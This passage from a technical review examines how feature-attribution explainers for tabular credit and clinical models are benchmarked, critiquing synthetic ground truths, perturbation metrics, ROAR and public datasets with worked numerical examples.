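*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) has the same difficulty. Moustafa generated 4,082 datasets, each with 10,000 rows and 48 features, in which different groups of rows follow different rules, and recorded which features determined each row's label. Moustafa then trained a standard model on every dataset and picked 11 datasets, ranging from the one it predicted best to the one it predicted worst. The model learned the rules least well on the hardest dataset, so the recorded features are least reliable there as a description of the model.

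Moustafa's check of the scoring itself is worth copying. Moustafa deliberately damaged the stored answers by removing features, adding wrong ones and shuffling the ranking, and confirmed that the score fell as the damage increased.

### When the model learns a different rule

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes the main pitfall of synthetic tests. If the labels depend on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D, a model can rely on C and D and still be very accurate.

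Suppose a lender has two measurements of credit utilization, one from a credit bureau and one from its own records, and they rarely differ by more than a point. The tester generates labels from a rule in which each point of the bureau figure adds 0.05 to the log-odds of default. The trained model instead gives the internal figure a weight of 0.05 and the bureau figure a weight of zero, perhaps because the bureau column had missing values. An applicant has a bureau figure of 80 and an internal figure of 79, and the reference profile has 30 for both.

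| | Bureau figure | Internal figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution under the data rule | 2.50 | 0 |
| Contribution in the trained model | 0 | 2.45 |

The tester marks an explainer wrong for reporting 0 and 2.45, which are exactly the right values for this model. It gives full marks to an explainer that reports 2.50 and 0, even though changing the bureau figure would not affect this model's score.

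Accuracy checks won't catch this, because the model's log-odds are off by only 0.05 for this applicant, so its predictions are nearly perfect. For the same reason, scoring only the cases the model gets right doesn't help. Accuracy checks are still worth running, because a model with poor accuracy has certainly not learned the rule, but a tester also needs at least one of the following.

- **Change each feature alone.** Lowering the bureau figure from 80 to 30 should reduce the log-odds by 2.5. Here it does nothing.
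- **Break the correlation.** Generate extra rows in which the two figures vary independently and run the model on them. A model that uses the internal figure will now make predictions that have little to do with the rule.
- **Use the rule itself as the model.** If the tester writes the scoring function by hand, there is no training step that could go wrong. *Rule of Thumb* includes tests of this kind, with models that are simple if-statements.
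- **Write the answer for the trained model.** If the model is readable, use its actual weights and ignore the rule that generated the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tried to prevent the problem with SynthGauss, a generator that produces a dataset of 5,000 rows and 20 features in well-separated clusters. In each cluster, a randomly chosen subset of the features, each with a random weight, determines the label. Features vary independently within a cluster, so a model cannot substitute one for another there. The researchers offer a proof that the most accurate possible model must rely on the right features in every cluster.

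The proof doesn't cover every model trained on the data. In the paper's tests, the logistic regression reached 81.76 percent accuracy and the neural network 90.32 percent, so the logistic regression is not the most accurate model. The features are independent only within a cluster. The cluster centers lie six or more units out along different features, while rows within a cluster vary by about one unit. A model needs those features to tell which cluster a row belongs to, even where the stored answer gives them no credit. If an explainer replaces one of them with an average value, the row leaves its cluster and the score may change a lot. The stored answers therefore better suit explainers that make tiny changes to a row than those that compare it with a distant reference.

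### Why a coefficient is not a contribution

It is easy to write down the wrong answer even for a model that anyone can read. Suppose a model adds 0.04 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of utilization and 0.8 for each late payment. An applicant has 90 percent utilization, the reference profile has 30 percent, and neither has any late payments.

If the question is why this applicant scored worse than the reference, the formula for additive models applies, and for a linear model it reduces to the coefficient times the distance from the reference:

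$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - r_j)$$

Utilization contributes $0.04 \times 60 = 2.4$ and late payments contribute $0.8 \times 0 = 0$. A ranking by raw coefficients puts late payments first, even though this person has none. The ranking also depends on the units. If the lender records utilization as a fraction, its coefficient becomes 4 and it moves to the top, although its contribution is still 2.4 and the model makes the same predictions.

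A coefficient measures how much the score changes when a feature changes by one unit. It is the same for every applicant, so it doesn't by itself show how much the feature contributed to a particular applicant's score.

Agarwal and colleagues use raw coefficients as the known answer for the logistic regressions in their benchmark. On HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit, LIME's rankings correlated with this answer at 0.946 and SHAP's at 0.291. Three methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the model's output changes with each feature, scored 1.000. *Rule of Thumb* objects that this standard makes the same explanation ideal for everyone, and that the methods with the best scores cannot explain individual predictions.

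The benchmark's settings support the objection. Integrated Gradients, one of the three perfect methods, averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the case, and normally multiplies the result by the distance between the two. Agarwal and colleagues turned that multiplication off. Gradient × Input, which multiplies the slope by the feature's value, scored 0.291, the same as SHAP. So this part of the benchmark mostly separates explainers by whether they multiply. SHAP's low score is therefore no reason to avoid it for a denial notice that compares an applicant with a reference.

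### Tests on transparent models

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, ran the largest of these tests on readable models. They trained 35 such models on 14 datasets and compared four explainers with each model's own workings. They used decision trees, linear and logistic regressions, and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each feature as separate evidence for or against a class. The table gives the precision of LIME and SHAP on three of the datasets. Precision is the share of the features an explainer named that were among the model's most important.

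| Dataset | Tree: LIME | Tree: SHAP | Logistic: LIME | Logistic: SHAP | Naive Bayes: LIME | Naive Bayes: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The tree results are the most reliable, because the known answer is the set of features on the row's path through the tree. Both explainers had high precision on the trees but low recall, the share of the true features that they selected. On the Adult data, SHAP's recall was 0.19. Much of the low recall comes from the scoring. Velmurugan and colleagues counted a feature as selected only if its weight fell in the top 5 percent of the range of weights, which often leaves a single feature. If the path has five features and only one can be selected, recall cannot exceed 0.2.

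The logistic regression results have the same flaw as OpenXAI's, since the known answer is again the raw coefficient. Velmurugan and colleagues recognize this, noting that SHAP's version for linear models computes the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. They suggest that SHAP suits people making decisions better than engineers inspecting a model.

Their answer for naive Bayes is doubtful too. They rank features by the difference between two likelihoods, but a naive Bayes classifier multiplies the odds by the ratio. A value with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.6 in the two classes has a difference of 0.3 and multiplies the odds by 1.5. A value with likelihoods of 0.10 and 0.01 has a difference of only 0.09 but multiplies the odds by 10. Their method ranks the first value higher, although the second changes the prediction far more.

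Velmurugan and colleagues warn that an explainer that is faithful to a simple model may not be faithful to a complicated one. One reason is that "SHAP" in their study was four different algorithms, one for trees, one for linear models and two for naive Bayes. A perfect score on trees is therefore evidence only about the tree algorithm. That algorithm should also do well on boosted trees, because a boosted model adds up the outputs of its trees, and the Shapley values of that sum equal the sums of the individual trees' Shapley values.

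No such argument exists for LIME. LIME fits a linear model, so it may do well on a logistic regression only because the two models have the same form.

Failures on simple models are more informative. If an explainer gets a two-feature linear model wrong, and the known answer matches the claim in the specification, the explainer or its settings are at fault, and no one should use it on a larger model until they have found the cause.

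### Linear, nonlinear and interacting rules

Katakam, of the credit company Credit Karma, tested how well explainers perform as the rule that assigns classes gets more complicated. Each dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. The rule computes a score for each class, adds random noise, and assigns the row to the class with the highest score. The rule has three versions, called regimes.

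- In the linear regime, each score is a weighted sum of the first five features.
- In the sparse nonlinear regime, the scores are $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$, $x_2x_3+x_4$ and $\cos(x_0+x_1)+x_3^2$.
- In the interaction regime, they are $x_0x_1+x_2$, $x_3x_4+x_5$ and $x_0x_3+x_1x_4$.

The other features are noise. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and repeated everything with four random seeds, each with new data and a new network. The networks got 92.1, 85.1 and 84.0 percent of the test cases right. In the linear regime, the known answer for a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which avoids the OpenXAI problem. In the other two regimes, the slope of the rule at the row being explained replaces the coefficient.

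Katakam used three metrics to score explanations, and only for correctly classified rows. Spearman correlation compares the explainer's full feature ranking with the true ranking. Top-k precision is the share of the k truly most important features that the explainer also ranks in its top k, where k is 5 or 6. Noise mass is the share of total attribution given to noise features, so lower is better. The table lists the three scores in that order.

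| Explainer | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 / 0.895 / 0.066 | 0.516 / 0.514 / 0.244 | 0.534 / 0.521 / 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 / 0.801 / 0.160 | 0.511 / 0.515 / 0.409 | 0.466 / 0.478 / 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.696 / 0.915 / 0.172 | 0.358 / 0.423 / 0.619 | 0.230 / 0.367 / 0.629 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 / 0.685 / 0.245 | 0.403 / 0.441 / 0.453 | 0.432 / 0.463 / 0.526 |
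| Input × gradient | 0.521 / 0.643 / 0.299 | 0.400 / 0.440 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.467 / 0.536 |

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method. It takes the slope of the network's output at the row, filters out directions in which the output rarely varies across the training data, and multiplies the rest by the distance from the mean. It scores best in seven of the nine comparisons. LIME has the best top-k precision in the linear regime, and SHAP leads by 0.001 in the sparse one, which is effectively a tie. LIME's Spearman correlation falls from 0.696 in the linear regime to 0.230 in the interaction regime, where it ranks last on every measure, so testing it only on linear rules would have missed this weakness.

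The Spearman scores look low partly because of how the measure handles ties. In the linear regime, the 15 noise features all have a true value of zero. An explainer that ranks the five real features perfectly but gives the noise features tiny, unequal values cannot score above about 0.76, so a score of 0.707 is close to that limit.

The known answers in the nonlinear regimes also put SHAP at a disadvantage. They multiply each feature's slope by its distance from the mean, as AGOP-IxG does. Take the score $x_0x_1+x_2$ for a row with values 1, 1 and 0.8, where all the means are zero. The known answer is then 1, 1 and 0.8, which ranks $x_2$ last. Exact Shapley values split the joint effect of $x_0$ and $x_1$, giving 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which ranks $x_2$ first. SHAP would lose points here even if its values were computed exactly.

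AGOP-IxG has its clearest lead on noise mass, but this result is open to a more serious doubt. Input × gradient uses the network's exact slope at each row. If the network had learned the linear rule, this method would give the noise features almost nothing, but it gives them 30 percent of the credit. Integrated Gradients, whose contributions add up to the change in the network's output between the mean and the row, gives them about 25 percent. Both methods probably credit the noise features because the network itself responds to them. In the two nonlinear regimes, the network fit every training label, including those that random noise had altered, which it could do only by memorizing rows.

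If so, AGOP-IxG scores well partly because its filter removes part of the network's actual behavior. Its explanations would then be closer to the rule behind the data than to the model, as in the utilization example.

Katakam tested only one type of neural network, so the ranking may not hold for boosted trees. On two real datasets, retraining the model without the top features showed little difference between the five explainers.

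### The usual public datasets

The correct attributions for real data aren't known, but testers still need real data for its realistic correlations, missing values and odd values. Studies in this area often use the same few public datasets. The row and feature counts below are from Agarwal and colleagues.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Main defects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Loans from the 1970s; wrong labels for some categories | South German Credit, a corrected version |
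| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | Negative codes for missing values | Treat the codes as missing |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | Codes such as 98 among the counts of late payments; many rows removed | The full version with 150,000 rows, after recoding |
| Adult income | 45,222 | 13 | US census data from 1994; not a lending decision | Folktables, built from newer census surveys |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 7 | Faulty follow-up periods in the reoffending label | Recompute the label; not suitable as a main test |
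| Pima diabetes | 768 | 8 | Zeros for missing measurements | Treat impossible zeros as missing |
| Framingham heart | 3,658 | 15 | One town's residents; only complete records kept | A larger clinical dataset |

Some of these defects affect explanations more than predictions. The usual version of German Credit lists 963 of the 1,000 applicants as foreign workers. The corrected version swaps the two category names, leaving 37 foreign workers. The swap doesn't change a model's predictions, but it reverses the meaning of an explanation that names this feature.

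In the Pima data, nearly half the patients have an insulin value of zero, which means nobody recorded a measurement. An explanation that credits a prediction to "low insulin" may be faithful to the model even though the patient has no recorded insulin measurement. Missing-value codes also distort reference profiles. If a HELOC column uses −9 for missing values, its average mixes real values with codes, which affects every contribution a tester measures against that average.

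Another problem with COMPAS, a set of records used to study predictions of reoffending, is that it is not always clear which data a paper uses. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as covering defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The well-known COMPAS file published by the news organization ProPublica covers people in Broward County, Florida, who received risk scores in 2013 and 2014. That file includes people who reoffended even if they were followed for less than two years, but includes everyone else only if they were followed for two full years, which inflates the reoffending rate.

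Small datasets also limit what a test can show. Holding out a fifth of the rows in Pima leaves 154 test cases. On German Credit, the logistic regression and the neural network in OpenXAI reached accuracies of 64 and 61.5 percent. A model that approved everyone would get about 70 percent, because 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. Agarwal and colleagues weighted the training to balance the two classes, which explains part of the shortfall. A tester can still check whether an explanation is faithful to such a model, but the explanation is unlikely to reveal much about credit.

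### TabArena's selection of 51 datasets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, reviewed 1,053 public datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks, largely by hand, and kept 51 as fit for comparing prediction models. They first removed duplicates, tables made from images or text, data generated by formulas, datasets whose target nobody would want to predict in practice, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, and those with license, quality or ethical problems. Of the 119 that remained, they dropped 68 because a random split into training and test rows was wrong for the task, for example because the rows were ordered in time.

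They also found that benchmarks often used the same name for different data. Some had removed features, merged classes or even changed the target. A tester should therefore record the exact version of a dataset, not only its name.

According to *Position* (2026), 30 of the 51 tasks are binary classification, 8 are multiclass classification and 13 are regression. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) counts ten application areas, with business and finance the most common. The selection includes German Credit, HELOC, Give Me Some Credit and the Pima data, but not Adult or COMPAS.

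TabArena is a good source of realistic tables, but it was not designed for testing explanations. It excludes generated data, so it has no cases with a known answer. It also excludes tasks that depend on time, so it misses conditions that many lenders and fraud teams face, such as applying a model trained on last year's customers to this year's. Datasets on the list may not have sensible codes, so the checks in the table above still apply.

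### A minimum test set

A lender or hospital can build a small set of tests that covers these weaknesses. The pass conditions assume that feature values are replaced independently and that the claim being tested is about contributions relative to a reference profile. Testing a different claim requires different known answers.

| Test | What to build | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written model | A scoring function with one linear effect, one threshold, one interaction and one pair of nearly identical features, only one of which it uses | The explainer matches the answers worked out by hand, apart from sampling error |
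| Trained synthetic model | The same rules, with about as many rows and features as the real table and the same type of model as in production; at least four seeds | The model passes the single-feature and broken-correlation checks, and the explainer then beats random rankings on every seed |
| Transparent model | A logistic regression and a small tree on the organization's own data | Contributions in the regression equal coefficient times distance; features that the tree never uses get zero |
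| Removed feature | The production model retrained without a column that is strongly correlated with others | The missing column gets zero |
| Public data | For credit, HELOC and TabArena's credit card default data (30,000 rows); for clinical models, its Diabetes130US data (71,518 rows) | The explainer runs without errors on missing values and categories, and others can repeat the results |
| Own cases | Several hundred held-out cases, including many close to the decision threshold | No known answer; keep these for tests that change the inputs |

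The tester should start with the hand-written model, because it takes an afternoon and a failure there can only come from the explainer, its settings or the tester's arithmetic. The trained synthetic model takes the most work. If it fails the check on single features, the tester should fix the data or the training before scoring any explanations. Each test should also include two artificial explainers, one that returns random numbers and one that returns the known answer. If the known answer doesn't get the best possible score, or the random numbers do nearly as well, the tester needs a different scoring method.

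## Testing explanations by changing the inputs

A perturbation test changes some features of a case, scores the altered row, and checks whether the score changes as the explanation implies. The test needs no labels, so an organization can run it on its own cases, even though their correct explanations are unknown, and on the exact model that makes the decisions. The result depends on which features the tester changes, what values replace them, and whether the altered row resembles the cases the model will score in use.

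### Six tests and the claims they check

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for a case $x$, where a higher score gives more support to the decision. For a loan denial, the score could be the log-odds of default. For a set of features $S$, let $x^{\setminus S}$ be the case with the features in $S$ set to their reference values, and let $x^{S}$ be the case with all other features set to their reference values.

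Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a list of features $R$:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. Both measures come from work on text models, where the tester deletes words. Most tabular models need a value in every column, so the tester has to supply a replacement. The tester first has to turn an attribution into a list of features, usually by taking the top ones. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a library of tests for tabular explanations, takes the top 30 percent.

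Faithfulness correlation and infidelity use the attribution's numbers, $\phi_j$:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{j \in S}\phi_j,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \phi_j I_j - \big[s(x) - s(x - I)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

For faithfulness correlation, the tester draws many sets $S$ of the same size, resets the features in each set, and correlates the falls in the score with the summed attributions. Infidelity uses a random list of changes $I$, one per feature, and tests how well the attribution predicts the size of the resulting fall. Doubling every number in an attribution leaves the correlation the same but changes the infidelity.

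The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top $k$ features and averages the movement in the model's output $f$, a number between 0 and 1, over $m$ draws:

$$\text{PGI} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|f(x) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\right|$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is a noisy copy of the case. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula but adds the noise to all the other features.

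| Test | Claim about the model | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Without the named features, the score would fall a long way | Large |
| Sufficiency | The named features nearly produce the score by themselves | Small |
| Faithfulness correlation | Sets of features with larger total attributions have larger effects | Near 1 |
| Infidelity | The attribution predicts how far the score moves | Near 0 |
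| PGI | Disturbing the top features moves the prediction | Large |
| PGU | Disturbing the other features hardly moves it | Small |

PGI ignores the direction of the movement. This is a drawback for a denial notice, because a feature that helped the applicant can count as much as one that hurt them. Ignoring signs makes more sense when the model predicts an amount, since the prediction can move either way. For example, when Sithakoul and colleagues ranked features by signed attributions for a model of diamond prices, the sufficiency curve dropped noticeably at both ends, because the features with the largest negative contributions came last. Ranking by absolute size removed the second drop.

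### One applicant, two verdicts

In the four-factor loan example, short history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. The delinquency adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5. The author calculated the scores below for this example.

| Reason list | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, utilization | 7 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |

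Resetting delinquency and utilization removes both the joint effect and delinquency's 3. Keeping only those two features leaves 3 of the original 9.5, because utilization has an effect only in combination with a short history. "Delinquency, utilization" scores better on comprehensiveness, and "delinquency, inquiries" on sufficiency. Which test is appropriate depends on what the notice claims.

Changing one setting can also reverse the result of a single test. The next table, which the author again calculated, gives the faithfulness correlation of two attributions for this applicant. One is the Shapley attribution, and the other assigns each factor the drop in the score when only that factor is reset to its reference value. The columns show how many factors the tester resets at a time.

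| Attribution (history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries) | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | −0.75 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Single resets: 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.34 | −0.92 |

When the tester resets one factor, history and utilization matter most, because resetting either removes their whole joint effect. When the tester resets three, the result depends on what the one remaining factor adds alone. History and utilization add nothing alone, so they now matter least. For this applicant, a faithfulness correlation is of little use unless the report also gives the number of factors reset at a time.

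Published tests vary in how many features they reset and how many times they repeat the test. Sithakoul and colleagues reset 20 percent of the features and draw 20 sets per case. *VARSHAP* (2025), which introduces an explainer based on variance, uses sets of six features and 100 runs. A tester can also mix sets of all sizes. Shanklin and colleagues prove that one such mixture, with the same weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, ranks reason lists of a given length exactly as the Wells Fargo procedure does. The Wells Fargo list therefore always ranks first on that version of the test, whatever the model.

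### Noise tests measure slopes

Infidelity and PGI usually add random noise to a row instead of returning features to a reference profile, which changes what they measure. In the earlier linear model, utilization has a coefficient of 0.04 and contributes 2.4 because the applicant is 60 points above the reference. If the noise lowers utilization by 10 points, the score falls by 0.4, but the infidelity formula multiplies 2.4 by 10 and predicts a fall of 24. The squared error is about 557, even though 2.4 is exactly the effect of the gap between the applicant and the reference. Using the raw coefficient, 0.04, as the attribution gives an error of zero.

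Sarpong and Commey show that, for any chosen distribution of changes, the attribution that minimizes infidelity is a smoothed slope of the model around the case. A tester who uses infidelity to check contributions should therefore first divide each one by the feature's distance from the reference.

The diamond results fit this explanation. Sithakoul and colleagues compared six explainers on a neural network, including saliency, which reports the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Saliency had the best infidelity (0.098, against 0.102 for Shapley values estimated by sampling) but the worst comprehensiveness (0.077 against 0.110) and the worst sufficiency (0.110 against 0.068). The infidelity gap is no larger than the variation between random seeds, so the diamond results alone are weak evidence. But over about 50 datasets, saliency came first on infidelity for 45 percent of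 the networks, while the sampled Shapley values came first at least 59 percent of the time on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and two other measures.

Small noise can also miss effects in tree models. If a boosted model splits on utilization only at 60 percent, an applicant at 85 percent would get the same score at 80 or 90. PGI computed with noise of a few points would then show no effect for utilization, even if crossing 60 would reverse the decision.

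### When the explainer and the test do the same thing

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues ran one of the broadest recent comparisons in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 classification datasets from TabArena, then explained individual predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature combinations. Feature ablation resets one feature at a time to its average and measures the change in the model's output.

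Pereira and colleagues scored the explanations with five metrics. Faithfulness Estimate is a faithfulness correlation that changes one feature at a time. Selectivity resets features cumulatively, starting with the top-ranked one, and measures how much of the model's score remains. The two sensitivity metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the row changes slightly, and complexity measures how widely an explanation spreads importance across the features. The table covers cases that all three models predicted correctly. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average over ten groups of models, which the researchers sorted by predictive performance.

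| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |
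| Complexity (lower is better) | 2.43 to 4.43 | 2.57 to 4.69 | 1.48 to 3.10 |

The paper prints Faithfulness Estimate with its sign reversed, so that lower is better for every metric. The table above restores the usual sign.

Feature ablation appears far more faithful than Kernel SHAP mostly because of how the test is designed. The explainer resets each feature and records the change in the model's output. The test then resets each feature again and checks whether the changes match. If both use the same replacement values and the same output, the correlation must be 1, as it is for the single resets in the four-factor loan. Averages slightly below 1 suggest that the settings did not match perfectly. Pereira and colleagues recognize that the shared logic can inflate the correlation, and they recommend comparing ablation with the other two explainers on Selectivity, where all three score almost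 the same.

Selectivity varies much more between groups of models than between explainers. The near tie among the three explainers is hard to interpret because the comparison has no random explainer. All three may rank features well, or almost any ranking might score about 0.5 on these datasets.

The sampling settings also limit what the study can show about LIME and Kernel SHAP. Each explanation used 200 artificial rows, enough to try every combination of seven features, but the datasets average 93 features and one has 1,776. Kernel SHAP fits one coefficient per feature, and 200 rows cannot determine 1,776 coefficients. Its low scores are partly due to estimation error, which a larger sample would reduce. LIME used a kernel width of 0.1. Its weighting formula therefore gives a neighbor at distance 1 a weight of $e^{-100}$, so most of the sample may have almost no effect on the explanation.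 Pereira and colleagues limit their conclusion that LIME is unreliable to the kernel settings they tried.

Five cases per class is a small sample for each dataset. In the sensitivity results for the best-performing models, LIME's average change (0.374) is larger than its maximum change (0.344). An average cannot exceed the maximum of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have been calculated from different altered rows or on different scales.

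Pereira and colleagues conclude that a dataset's complexity affects the quality of explanations more than the model's accuracy does. Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of features and the complexity metric. But much of that correlation comes from the metric's formula, because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of features, which is 1.4 for the smallest dataset and 7.5 for the largest.

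Explainers often work the same way as the tests used to evaluate them. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues, 2026) compared four explainers for models that predict from several linked tables. Three of the four work by masking columns, and so does the usual fidelity measure for such models. A good fidelity score is therefore weaker evidence of correctness for these three than for an explainer that works differently.

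### Rows that no applicant could have

Changing one input at a time can create impossible applicants. If a 50-year-old has 30 years of credit history, resetting age to a reference value of 20 produces a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit. Changing categories can cause the same problem. Many models store a category such as housing as separate yes/no columns for "owns", "rents" and "other". Randomly flipping these columns can mark an applicant as both owning and renting, and setting them all to zero leaves the applicant with no housing status. Replacing them with their averages makes the applicant, say, 60 percent owner and 30 percent renter.

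Changing inputs can create rows unlike any in the training data, and the model's scores for these rows can be almost anything. Suppose a boosted-tree model adds 3 to the log-odds for young people with very long credit histories, a combination that never appears in the training data. Age and history have no other effect on the score, so neither makes any difference among people who could exist. But for a 50-year-old with a very long credit history, resetting age to 20 raises the score by 3, so feature ablation gives age a contribution of −3. A Shapley calculation with a reference of age 20 and 5 years of history gives −1.5 to age and +1.5 to history.

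A perturbation test that resets age will confirm the ablation result because both run the model on the same impossible row. The test will also reject an explanation that correctly leaves age out. The explainer and the test agree about how the model behaves, but only on an input that no applicant will have. Testers can reduce this problem in several ways, though each has a drawback.

A tester can replace features with values copied from a real person's row, called a donor row. Sithakoul and colleagues list several ways to choose the donor, such as taking a row with a different label or the row farthest away within the data. Although each copied value is real, copying only the age from a 20-year-old donor still creates the impossible applicant above. Donors help most when the tester copies related features together or picks donors who resemble the case on the features left unchanged. The result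 also varies with the donor, so the tester needs to average over many donors, and each one requires another call to the model.

Conditional replacement, which fills in values that usually accompany the others, avoids most impossible rows, but it needs a good model of how the features depend on each other. It also measures what a feature adds to the information in the others, so a feature the model relies on can look unimportant. In the two-feature model that outputs utilization and ignores total balance, suppose the applicant has a value of 2 on both. Resetting utilization to its average lowers the score by 2. Under conditional replacement, utilization has an expected value of 1.6 given the balance, so the expected score falls by only 0.4. Keeping only the balance also lowers the expected score by just 0.4, so an explanation that lists only the balance looks nearly sufficient even though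 the model ignores it.

Grouping related columns, such as all those for housing, is the easiest remedy, and there is rarely a reason not to use it for categories. However, a test on groups cannot show which column in the group mattered. For example, grouping age with credit history would prevent the impossible 20-year-old, but an auditor looking for age discrimination needs to see the effect of age on its own.

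A tester can write a few validity rules, such as "credit history cannot exceed age minus 18", and count how many altered rows break them. If 30 percent do, even a high test score is hard to trust.

### Removing features and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed another response to impossible rows in 2019, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". If a model has never seen a row with the feature missing, the tester can train a new one that has. Katakam applied ROAR to the same five explainers as in the synthetic tests, in five steps:

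1. Explain every row in the training data and average the attributions into one ranking of features.
2. Replace the top 5 percent of features with their averages, in both the training and the test rows.
3. Train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with the top 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent.
5. Compute the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster, so the ranking found more useful features.

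Retraining avoids testing the model on unfamiliar altered rows, but it also replaces the model that the tester wanted to examine. The lender has two nearly identical measurements of utilization, and its model uses only the internal figure, so a faithful explainer ranks that figure first. When the tester removes it and retrains, the new model switches to the credit bureau's figure and stays just as accurate. ROAR then gives the explainer a worse score, although the explanation was right. ROAR measures how much useful information the top features contain that the others lack. This can help a developer decide which columns to keep, but it doesn't help a declined applicant. ROAR also scores a single ranking averaged over everyone, so it cannot detect errors that cancel out between cases.

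Katakam found that the five explainers' areas differed by at most about 1.7 percent on the Adult income data, from 0.3940 for Integrated Gradients to 0.4005 for AGOP-IxG. On the credit card default data, they differed by up to about 2.4 percent, from 0.3743 for LIME to 0.3834 for Input × Gradient. Integrated Gradients ranked best on the Adult data but fourth on the credit data. Katakam concludes that all five identify comparably important features.

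The explainers differ more than the percentages suggest. The original network had an accuracy of 81.5 percent on Adult, so the area would be 0.4075 if removing features in ranked order did not lower accuracy. Guessing "low income" for everyone is right about 75 percent of the time, so even a perfect ranking could hardly get below 0.376. Measured from 0.4075, the area falls by 0.0135 for Integrated Gradients, nearly twice the drop of 0.0070 for AGOP-IxG. On the credit data, the original network had an accuracy of 77.4 percent, but predicting "no default" for everyone would be right about 78 percent of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of what the network loses when features are removed.

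Sarpong and Commey describe ROAR as a comparison with removing features at random, but Katakam's results don't include that comparison. It would matter here because, under four of the five rankings, accuracy on Adult rose to about 82 percent after the top 5 to 10 percent of features were removed. Katakam attributes this rise to redundant features, which the retrained model can use instead of the removed ones.

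The cost is considerable even for small tables. Katakam's experiment took 200 training runs and about seven hours on a powerful graphics processor.

### Checking the tests themselves

If these metrics all measured faithfulness, they would at least roughly agree on which explanations are better. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested this at the bank Capital One. They used a logistic regression and a neural network for each of five datasets, one synthetic and four public. They then used the metrics to rank twelve sets of explanations, from three explainers with four kinds of reference profile each, along with a set of random numbers. They found little consensus between the metrics' rankings.

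They also ran a controlled experiment using the logistic regression on synthetic data. They began with explanations that multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, then shuffled a growing share of them between cases. As more people receive someone else's explanation, the score on a good metric should get steadily worse. Only the area under an ablation curve did this. That metric disturbs features in the order of their attributions and measures how quickly the model's predictions deteriorate. PGI moved up and down. A third metric, which compares the overall shape of different sets of explanations, barely changed until half the rows had the wrong explanation. It doesn't use the model's predictions on altered rows. It gives better scores to explanations that resemble the other candidates, so a bad explanation will probably score best if most of the candidates are bad.

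PGI failed because it rewards ranking features by their slopes, while Barr and colleagues were using it to test a claim about contributions. In a linear model, adding noise of a fixed size to a feature changes the log-odds by an amount that depends on the feature's coefficient, not on the applicant's value. The same ranking therefore gets the best PGI for every applicant, and shuffling explanations between applicants need not lower the score.

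PGI was also sensitive to its settings. On a spam dataset with a neural network, Barr and colleagues explained predictions with Integrated Gradients from different reference profiles. PGI ranked profiles from the opposite class highest when it disturbed up to 11 features, a sample of training rows highest from 12 to 41 features, and the median profile highest after that. With normally distributed noise, it ranked random numbers above the median profile at one setting. Drawing replacement values from the data changed the order again. The ablation curves also depended on how categories were treated. They rose and fell when Barr and colleagues disturbed yes/no columns separately, but declined more steadily when they regrouped the columns into their original categories.

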